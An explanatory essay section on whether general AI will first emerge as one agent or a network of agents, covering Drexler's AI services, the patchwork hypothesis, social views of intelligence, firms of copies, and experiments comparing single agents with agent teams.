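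The example shows a weakness in the argument. People often care about what kind of person they will be, and an AI could likewise want to remain one that asks permission. That desire is also about the future, so the AI would act to preserve it. Reflection would still tend to make the AI more consistent, but it could settle on a stable mixture of motives instead of a single goal. People vary a good deal in how consistent their motives are, and some become noticeably less conflicted as they age without turning into fanatics.

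A single agent can also be made of different kinds of components. One component could hold the goal, make the plan and assign tasks so narrow that the other components need no long-term aims of their own. Similarly, a person who uses a program to predict a protein's shape is still one agent. This arrangement may be slower than one that gives its components more freedom, but it should be better at sticking to a plan.

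Training can give the parts of a system consistent aims only if the parts are trained together. When a developer rewards a whole system for its final result, any part that works against the others lowers the score, and training will tend to correct it. If different companies train agents separately and a customer later connects them, each agent keeps its original aims unless somebody trains the combination as a whole.

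## Arguments that general intelligence will first appear in a network

A network of AI systems could have general ability even if none of its members did. A large hospital can treat almost any illness, although none of its doctors could do so alone. Several researchers expect the first AGI to be general in this way, but disagree about what the network would consist of. Eric Drexler expected a growing collection of narrow services that people would commission and combine. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a patchwork of agents that different companies build for their own purposes, in which general ability might appear without anyone planning it. Another group, mostly at Google, argues that intelligence has always belonged to societies, and expects the next step to be a mixed society of people and machines.

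### AI research as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, started from how people make AI rather than from what a mind is like. He pointed out that research and development consists of tasks. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it will gradually take over the parts of AI research that people still do. In 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to decide what the search should cover. Each improvement speeds up work on the next, so the technology as a whole can improve itself without any single program rewriting its own code.

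In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), some systems develop and test products, and the products stay fixed until somebody upgrades them. A superhuman translator, one of his examples, would need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but it would only turn one text into another and would not need the means to design new AI systems. Developers can also pool experience from many copies of a product. Self-driving cars may together cover millions of miles a day, and a central system can learn from all of that driving before it sends every car the same upgrade.

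Drexler described general intelligence as the ability to supply new services as people ask for them. One service would interpret a client's request and ask questions about it. Others would suggest ways to meet it, build and test the result, and monitor it in use. If the services together could meet any request that a person could, the whole system would be generally intelligent, even though each service did a bounded job. Clients could also order agents for particular tasks. Drexler expected high-level services to arrive before any AGI agent. He thought there would then be little reason to build an agent that modifies itself, because the services would already do everything useful that it could.

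CAIS does not imply slow progress. Drexler thought that basic research on algorithms could be recursive and fast, because people could focus their checks on the finished applications, which are outside the research loop.

The argument about tasks is a good reason to think that an intelligence explosion could happen without a self-modifying agent, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody would want a general agent. Even if services meet the needs of an economy, a person might pay a lot for an agent that earns money without supervision. An army might want one that reacts faster than a collection of services that have to coordinate with each other. Gwern's point that people slow down the tools they supervise also applies here.

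Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and concluded that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though he had not anticipated anything like language models. Developers were using language models to help train other language models, much as he had expected of research services. Language models also supported his distinction between learning and acting, because they had learned an enormous amount from text without pursuing any goal in the world.

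Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could provide many, depending on the prompt and any extra training. He saw some support for his view in this, because a general model makes specialised products easy to produce. But he had also argued in 2019 that a single agent with every ability would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he now accepted that language models had undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

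That concession matters more for a forecast than the parts that proved correct, because if the same model is behind every service, the general ability is already in the model and the services are uses of it. Drexler may still be right that systems with bounded roles, which he calls open agencies, are safer and easier to inspect than one powerful agent. But this is advice about how to use general intelligence, and it does not require the generality to come from the network.

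### The patchwork hypothesis

The idea that many narrow agents could add up to a general intelligence was circulating by the summer of 2025. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, compares the process to swarm intelligence in nature, where complex behaviour comes from the bottom up. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of patchwork AGI. Some groups of agents might work like companies, with a common purpose, and others like markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has.

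Their example is a report on a company's finances that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. Agent A divides up the request and asks agent B, which can search, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

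In this example, agents B and D differ mainly in which tools they can use. If agent A had a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code, it could probably do the whole job, and the client would have one agent with a better scaffold. The hypothesis requires agents with different skills. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that these differences could come from scaffolds, which developers often build around the knowledge and habits of one field. Such a scaffold makes the agent better at that field's work and sometimes worse at everything else.

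Their economic argument is that a leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a specialist costs a twentieth as much as the general model and can handle 90 percent of requests. If a company sends those to the specialist and the rest to the general model, its bill falls to

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

of what it was, before the cost of sorting the requests. Savings like this would encourage companies to build many specialists, along with programs called routers that decide which one gets each request. Tomašev and colleagues think that specialists may stay slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, and no single agent in it would be the AGI.

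But the cheap arrangement in this calculation still uses the general model for the tenth of requests that nothing else can handle. A company that wants to show what its best model can do will pay for the expensive answer, so cost is a poor guide to which system will first be able to do all of the work, even though it is a good guide to which systems will do most of it.

The agents in a network also need to find and understand each other. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. Without a shared standard, a hundred agents would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair. With a standard, each agent has to implement it only once. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements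 in the agents' skills. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge, but if it takes almost no effort, the network could grow complex very quickly.

General ability might emerge gradually as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly if the necessary skills are already there and the difficulty is in dividing up the work. In that case, a person or an automated process could install a better orchestrator that makes many new tasks possible at once. The network might not even need a central orchestrator, since agents could find each other in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack. But a sudden jump requires a lot of unused skill, and the better agents already are at finding help, the less a new orchestrator can add.

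People might also supply some of the missing abilities. Almost any network would seem general with enough human help, so Tomašev and colleagues say a network that includes people can count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating while people just carry out narrow expert tasks or physical work. This doesn't fit well with their own description of the mature agent economy, in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. That economy would not meet their condition for a patchwork AGI.

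Since nobody would launch a patchwork AGI, one might exist for some time before anyone noticed. The main sign Tomašev and colleagues propose is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members could solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters with heavy traffic, which might act as the network's core. If general ability builds up continuously, following the trend will be more useful than checking whether the network has passed any threshold.

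The main sign would be hard to establish, because to show that no member could do a task alone, a tester would have to give each member the same tools, time and computing power that the whole network used. Toby Walsh challenges a single model by finding something easy that it can't do. That method is also difficult to apply to a network when no particular agent receives the questions and nobody owns the whole network.

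### A mathematical case for specialists

Specialists may be cheaper to run. In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that specialists also learn better. They model the world as *K* separate tasks. The inputs to all the tasks lie in a space with many dimensions, *D*, where a dimension is roughly one independent way inputs can differ. The inputs to any one task vary in only a few of these ways, at most *d*.

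A single model has to learn everything from *N* examples as one problem in *D* dimensions. The network has a router that recognises each task and passes it to a specialist, which has to learn only its own simpler problem. Leaving out constants, their errors are about

single model: *N*^(−1/*D*)

network: *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

To reduce the error to ε, the single model therefore needs about (1/ε)^*D* examples and the network about (*K*/ε)^*d*. With *D* = 20, *d* = 4, ten tasks and an error of 0.1, the single model needs about 10²⁰ examples and the network about 10⁸. Liao and colleagues call the advantage exponential. It is exponential in the number of dimensions, but both errors fall only as a power of the number of examples, *N*.

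Nearly all of this gap comes from their assumption that the single model has no information about the structure of the data, so it has to cover the whole *D*-dimensional space, including regions where no input ever falls. Real learning methods can avoid this. For example, a program that copies the answer from the most similar training example needs examples only near the inputs it will receive. If those inputs vary in four ways, its error depends on four dimensions rather than twenty. Once the single model can also use the data's structure, most of the network's advantage disappears.

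Other assumptions favour the network. The tasks have to separate cleanly, and the estimate of routing errors assumes they share almost no useful information. If skills transfer between tasks, dividing the examples among *K* specialists wastes part of their value. The main result also assumes that the router almost never picks the wrong specialist. When Liao and colleagues allow for mistakes, the error rate of a neural-network router grows roughly with the square root of *K*, so beyond some number of specialists, adding more makes the system worse. *K* also raises the error in the network's own formula, so dividing the work more finely helps only if each task becomes simpler.

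Liao and colleagues call their second argument the "Average Trap". If the best setting of a model's weights differs from task to task, a model trained on the average of all the tasks will end up at a compromise that is not the best for any of them. The extra loss on each task grows with the square of the distance between the compromise and that task's best setting. This can happen in a small model. But a very large model may have many settings that are equally good for a task, and one of them might be good for all the tasks at once. In the same paper, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training examples perfectly, in which case no compromise on those examples is necessary.

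The proof then extends to agents that pass work to one another, where mistakes can spread. If ten agents work in sequence and each has a 95 percent chance of doing its part correctly once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. Liao and colleagues add a factor to the error formula for how strongly each agent's mistakes affect the final answer, and their result holds only if designers limit this factor. They recommend adding agents that check or vote on the work after long chains and before critical decisions. They accept that existing multi-agent systems often fail, and attribute this largely to poor arrangement of the agents.

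Even with better assumptions, the mathematics would not show that the specialists have to be separate agents. Some language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a component sends each input to a few of the model's many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues treat this as a simple case of their own routing scheme, and argue that separate agents can do more because they can reason over many steps and use tools. But a company could get the same benefit from specialisation by putting all the specialists inside one model.

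### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base their forecast on the history of life and culture. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy, and they say the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

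Evans and colleagues think language models continue this sequence, because they learn from a written record that people produced together. The next step would be a society of eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, or eventually trillions. An agent with a difficult problem can copy itself, divide the problem among the copies and combine their results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, so groups would form as needed and dissolve afterwards. In some groups one person would direct many agents, and in others one agent would serve many people. Evans and colleagues think institutions for agents deserve as much effort as the agents themselves. Their example is a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

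Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, a commentary on their essay, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", meaning that it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Much of the intelligence would then be in the rules and feedback that connect the parts, and a good arrangement of weaker models could often beat a nominally smarter one working alone. People are full members of these societies, whereas they are mainly clients in CAIS and fill gaps in a patchwork AGI.

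The history supports the social view less clearly than Evans and colleagues suggest. They link intelligence to group size by citing Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates living in larger groups have larger brains relative to their bodies. Individual brains therefore changed along with societies. Group living was also not enough by itself, since chimpanzees live in groups and never developed writing. The invention of writing and law fits the social view much better, because people invented both with roughly the brains their ancestors had long before.

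Machines may also not need societies for the same reasons people do. A person lives for some decades, reads a tiny fraction of what others have written, and can pass on a skill only by teaching it. A language model has already learned from much of the written record, and its developer can copy it whenever a computer is free to run it. Machines may need partners for other reasons, such as the limit on how much material one model can work with at a time, but we can learn little about those reasons from the history of primates and scribes.

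The social view is also hard to refute. Evans and colleagues count the internal debates of a single reasoning model, which they call a "society of thought", as social intelligence. If a company released one model that could do everything a person can, Evans and colleagues could say that the society was inside it. Their forecast would be testable only if it specified that the society must consist of agents that run separately, and that no single agent with the same resources could match the whole group.

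### Firms made of copies

The fully automated firm that Dwarkesh Patel described in 2025 falls between one agent and a network of different agents. Its workers are copies that share what they know. Instead of finding and training a thousand more good engineers, as a human company must, the firm could copy one that is already good. Whatever one copy learned from a customer could also become available to the rest.

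Such a firm would have advantages in coordination. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth, and that copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. One agent could also, in principle, coordinate every member directly, whereas a human company in which each manager supervises ten people needs four layers of management for ten thousand workers.

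The coordinator would still have to handle all the messages. If ten thousand agents each send it a 500-word report, it has to read five million words. If it reads summaries instead, the agents that write them decide what is important enough to pass on, as middle managers do.

The number of AI copies could become enormous. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, for a total of about 11, which they round down. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They caution that better AI may need much more computing power per copy,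 and that developers may use a large share of it for research.

Some researchers treat large collectives of agents as a route from AGI to superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four such routes. An organisation could take this route even if the first AGI were a single agent. The patchwork hypothesis makes the bolder claim that a collective could become generally intelligent before any of its members did.

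Extra copies may also add more speed than intelligence. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. One likely reason is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* agents each estimate some quantity. Their errors have a variance (a measure of spread) of σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has a variance of

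σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and extra agents keep reducing the variance. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents reduce the variance to 55 percent of one agent's, and even a billion can't reduce it below 50 percent. Specialists with different training should make less similar mistakes, so a patchwork could gain more from each new member, but its members would share fewer aims and communicate less easily than copies do.

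Copies are more useful where somebody can recognise a correct answer, because then only one of them has to succeed. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a proof, a hundred copies have about a 63 percent chance. Mathematics is a field where correct answers can be recognised, and many people credit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to a large swarm of agents. Naam says that the evidence is still thin and that better ways of dividing up problems could change how much copies help.

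One objection is that a firm of copies is a single system running in many places. The copies have the same weights, so each has the full range of abilities, and the others only add speed. Removing a member is one way to distinguish such a firm from a team whose members have different abilities. The team that wrote the financial report could no longer extract figures from the filings if it lost its document reader, while Patel's firm would work only very slightly more slowly with one fewer copy. By this test, the first AGI in Patel's story is the individual worker, and the firm comes later, perhaps only by the time it takes to make the copies.

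The test works less well once the copies have different jobs. Copies with different instructions, notes and permissions can do quite different things, and a copy assigned to find faults in a plan may notice what the copy that wrote it missed. Some tasks may also involve more material than any one copy can keep track of, however long it works. The firm would then have an ability that no worker has alone, even though the workers are identical.

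| Picture | Members | What coordinates them | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Task-bounded services, with agents as one product | Clients, and services that build other services | One agent covers the full range of tasks before the services do |
| Patchwork, in Tomašev and colleagues | Different agents, often from different makers | Routers, orchestrators or markets | The best single agent can do whatever the network can |
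| Social view, in Evans and colleagues | People and agents | Institutions and defined roles | One model reaches general ability without separate partners |
| Patel's automated firm | Copies that share knowledge | Shared learning and direct communication | Copies add speed but no new abilities |

### Whether services merge into one agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Drexler in 2019 that a collection of services would tend to turn into one integrated agent. Combining services for a new purpose is itself difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world, so a system that did it well would already be close to a general intelligence, with the services as its tools. Competition also favors integration. If one AI gave a chief executive advice that the executive could not improve on, and another carried it out better than the staff could, the executive would only cause delay.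 The company would then have good reason to join the two systems and give the result a broad goal, such as increasing its share value.

Ngo's argument also applies to the patchwork hypothesis. In the financial-report example, agent A has to determine what a good report contains and which agent can supply each part, and it has to detect if agent C has taken a figure from the wrong year. The other agents have easier jobs. If A can do this for any task a client brings, then A is probably the AGI, and it uses the other agents as tools.

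Markets are a partial answer to this. Prices coordinate millions of buyers and sellers without any of them understanding the whole economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think markets could coordinate agents too. But buyers have to know what to ask for, so somebody still has to turn an unusual request into orders that suppliers can fill, which is the hardest part of A's job.

Researchers could test where a network's general ability lies by replacing its orchestrator with a much weaker one and keeping the specialists the same. If the network still handled nearly everything, its ability would be spread among the members, as the patchwork hypothesis requires. If it failed at most unfamiliar tasks, the ability would be mainly in the orchestrator. Researchers could then restore the original orchestrator and weaken the specialists to see how much the specialists had contributed.

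Some work would stay divided among agents even if one agent could do all of it. A hospital won't give its patients' records to every outside agent, so even a very capable agent may have to query the hospital's own agent. Such networks would probably be common in a world with AGI, but they would exist because of ownership and privacy, so they are weak evidence about how AGI will first arise.

Ngo also argued that the services stage might pass before AI became powerful enough to be seriously dangerous, in which case safety plans designed for services would prepare people for the wrong kind of system. This is a serious objection to Drexler's safety advice but a much weaker one to the forecast, since services would still have come first. The importance of coming first depends on the length of the lead. If a network could do the full range of human tasks ten years before any single agent could,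 companies and laws would have time to adapt to it, and it would deserve to be called the first form of AGI. A lead of three months would hardly matter. Language models make a short lead more likely, because most networks now use agents that run on already broad models, and a better model improves both the single agent and the network. The network stays ahead only if combining agents still adds capability after each agent has improved.

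## Experiments that compare one model with a group of agents

Researchers have run small experiments to test whether connecting agents adds ability, giving the same task to one agent and to a group. A fair comparison is hard to design because ten agents usually do much more computing than one, and a single agent often improves too when it gets more time or more attempts. Some experimenters therefore give the single agent as many tokens as the whole group. Others run ten agents with no contact between them and compare the best of their ten results with the team's, so that any advantage for the team must come from communication among its members. Some of the best-known gains were measured without either control, and the team used more computing than the single agent.

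### Chains and independent attempts

Whether a group helps depends heavily on how the parts of a task fit together. Suppose that a task has five steps, that each step needs the result of the one before, and that an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It completes the task with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Giving each step to a different agent doesn't improve the chance of success if the agents are equally good. It may lower that chance, because an agent can leave out something the next one needs. If each of the four handovers works 97 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 69 percent.

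Now suppose that an agent solves a hard problem only 40 percent of the time, but that a perfect checker recognises any correct solution. If five agents try independently, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

These agents are much less reliable than the ones in the chain, but working as a group helps them a lot because one success is enough and failures do no harm. The checker is essential. If the five agents vote instead, and all the wrong ones give the same answer, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

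With a checker, one agent could also make five separate attempts, one after another, using the same amount of computing as a team. A team is worth using only if it does better than that, so its members must exchange something useful, such as a partial result or a warning about a dead end.

### Five ways to organise the same models

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the members debated with each other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. The prompts and tools were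 the same throughout. To keep the budgets equal, each team member got fewer rounds of work than a single agent did.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | 57% better than one agent |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | 35% worse |
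| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | 11% worse |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a command line | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 19% worse |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 15% worse |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 70% worse |

Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent, but results varied widely. The finance tasks split easily into parts. One agent can read the news and regulatory decisions while another studies the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, without waiting for each other. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each action changes what the player can do next. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised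 team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Because the budget was fixed, the messages about these unnecessary jobs left less room for thinking.

The independent teams did worst on PlanCraft, web research and software faults. These teams had no checker, and a program that just joins five outputs keeps the mistakes along with the correct answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the calculation about five independent attempts.

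Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Some ceiling is plausible, since a team has less to add when one agent is already good, but the exact number is less reliable. It depends on a statistical interaction that they treat as only a directional pattern after accounting for having just six benchmarks, and decentralised teams gained on Workbench even though single agents scored 63 percent there. Single-agent success also can't explain the results without considering task structure. Single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the best kind of team gained 81 percent on the first and 2 percent on the second.

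The budgets may have been less equal than they look. Centralised teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate, about 46 percent, but Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens by that count. The small differences on the two programming benchmarks also mean little, because the study used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

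### Teams that spend more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports one of the largest gains for a team of agents over a single agent. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research, and several agents running Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, searched at the same time. The team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test of research questions. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

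The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that these teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

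Anthropic did not report how well one agent would have done with four times the budget, and a single agent might not have been able to use the extra. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Each searcher on the team has its own limit, reads a great deal, and passes on a short summary, so the team can cover more text than one model could. This is a real advantage, but it will shrink as models become able to handle more text. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for most programming, which has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

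By the autumn of 2026, using teams of agents was improving results in programming as well. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, which gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and requires it to write a new program that behaves the same way. Teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single Sol agent, at three to seven times the cost. Samway and colleagues did not try to match the budgets, and instead studied where additional spending improves results most.

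Workers helped most with planning. When the lead agent used them only to explore the original program, then wrote and tested the new one itself, the team scored as well as one that shared out every stage, at half the cost. Exploration can be divided, like the finance tasks, because one worker can try out the commands while another studies the error messages. Writing the code is harder to divide because the lead has to fit the pieces together, and adding more than four workers at that stage brought little further benefit. On a second benchmark, *Commit0*, which supplied an outline of the finished program, there was less to discover, and workers were most useful for writing code. The version tested has only 16 tasks, so this reversal is suggestive at best.

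There also seems to be a limit on how large such a team should be. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of about eight, and more as the team grew further. This measures token use, though, and a team could use its tokens less efficiently and still write better software.

### One agent with the team's budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs, including a debate, a group with assigned roles and a sequence of agents that each did one step. It gave the single agent and each team the same maximum number of tokens for thinking. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer was founded.

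With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, and the best team design answered 38.8 percent. At larger budgets the single agent's lead almost vanished, with scores of 42.6 and 42.3 percent at 10,000 tokens, but the single agent also used far fewer of the tokens it was allowed. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

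Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. The theorem applies to an ideal reader, however, and real models overlook things. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the material with random ones, the sequence of workers overtook the single agent. Irrelevant extra sentences did not have this effect. The theorem also leaves out teams whose members bring in new information by searching or running tests, which is most of what Anthropic's researchers and Samway and colleagues' planners did.

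On 1,175 of the harder questions, a single agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33 percent, and a team of workers using the same model in sequence scored 29 percent. Both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. A perfect checker choosing between their answers would have scored 39 percent. The team found answers that the single agent had missed, but it had no reliable way to recognise them.

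A single model can play every member of a team if the members are all copies of that model and take turns. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, one model given each member's instructions in turn produces the same conversations, with the same probabilities, as separate copies would. The single model can also use less computation, because it reuses its earlier calculations on shared text that separate copies would each process again. The proof does not cover teams of different models, and a model that plays the parts one at a time loses the speed of working in parallel.

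*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent at planning routes for robots that must not collide. Over twenty runs, the team's routes scored about 4 percent better on average, and the median search took the same time for both. The team reached a set standard in all twenty runs and the single agent in sixteen, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The debate inside one model

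As the previous section described, Evans and colleagues argue that a single reasoning model already contains a "society of thought". The experiments behind this view are in Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, which shares two authors with the essay in *Science*. Kim, Lai and colleagues collected the written reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems and used a separate model to look for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective or a disagreement. After adjusting for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found that it was 35 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers than that of an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective.

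A model might reason in this style without benefiting from it, so Kim, Lai and colleagues tried to change the style directly. They studied a smaller model trained to imitate R1, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. One feature was active where a text expressed surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They tested its effect on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which ask for a target number to be made from given numbers using arithmetic. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

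This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that dialogue does. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results more often and abandon failing approaches, which would help with Countdown whether or not the reasoning sounded like a conversation. A statistical analysis in the paper attributes less than a quarter of the gain to such habits, though it counts only those the judging model detected. If conversation in general were responsible, other conversational features should have helped nearly as much, but strengthening a randomly chosen one improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated feature. Suppressing the surprise feature lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so the model's normal performance seems to have depended little on it.

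Their training experiments are more convincing. They first taught some copies of a small model to solve problems as a dialogue between characters, and others to solve the same problems as a monologue. Both groups then practised Countdown and were rewarded for correct answers and the right format, but not for conversation. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group solved about 38 percent of the puzzles and the monologue group 28 percent. With a different small model, the dialogue group scored 40 percent after 150 steps and the monologue group 18 percent. Copies of the first model with neither kind of preparation began to produce questions and disagreement in their own reasoning as they practised, and eventually caught up with the dialogue group.

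An argumentative style probably helps small models learn to solve puzzles, but this result doesn't show whether it matters as much in models hundreds of times larger. The result supports forecasts that the first AGI will be a single agent more than forecasts that it will be a society of agents, because all the characters share one set of weights. If a model can get the benefits of debate inside its own reasoning, working with other agents adds less.

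### Many small teams

The strongest recent evidence for real teams comes from much longer tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve hours for each of twelve tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and breaking into a web browser. An automatic scorer rated every attempt. Nearly all the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Team members had no manager and shared a forum where they could post notes.

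With enough computing for 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and scored 27 percent higher on average. On the proof, the best team scored 54.8 points out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it lost to the ten small teams on all four, by 8 to 30 percent.

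Their explanation is mostly statistical. If the scores of agents or teams follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts has an expected score of

*μ* + *σaₙ*

where *aₙ* is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so it grows slowly. On a task of classifying the points in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. Teamwork raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. One big team gets only a single draw, so it wins only if its size makes it much better on average, and in these experiments the average score fell between 64 and 100 agents.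 The formula is only a rough guide, since it wrongly predicted which side would win on three of the twelve tasks.

The most important comparison for the forecasts is a smaller one, between a team of ten agents and the best of ten agents working alone. On the same classification task, the team averaged 79.0 and the best lone agent averaged 69.1. Both used ten agents for twelve hours, so the difference must have come from what the team members shared. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on eight of the twelve tasks. Giving a lone agent twelve hours instead of six raised its average score on the classification task only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points.

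This result differs from Tran and Kiela's, probably mostly because the tasks differ. In a twelve-hour search, agents have many approaches to try and can all see from the scores which ones work, but they have neither advantage on a question with one short chain of facts. There were also only ten or eleven runs of each team, so the "best of ten teams" on any one task is close to a single measurement.

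Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with an orchestrator that handed out the work and collected reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than lone agents at every budget. Workers spent time waiting and could learn about each other's findings only through the orchestrator. This doesn't show that orchestrators are always harmful, since centralised teams did best on the finance tasks and Samway and colleagues' teams all had a lead agent. An orchestrator is more useful when the job can be divided up in advance than when nobody yet knows what will work.

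The forum helped largely because agents copied each other. In one run, after an agent submitted a new best solution, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but it also draws the whole team towards the same idea, which is probably one reason the team of 100 did poorly.

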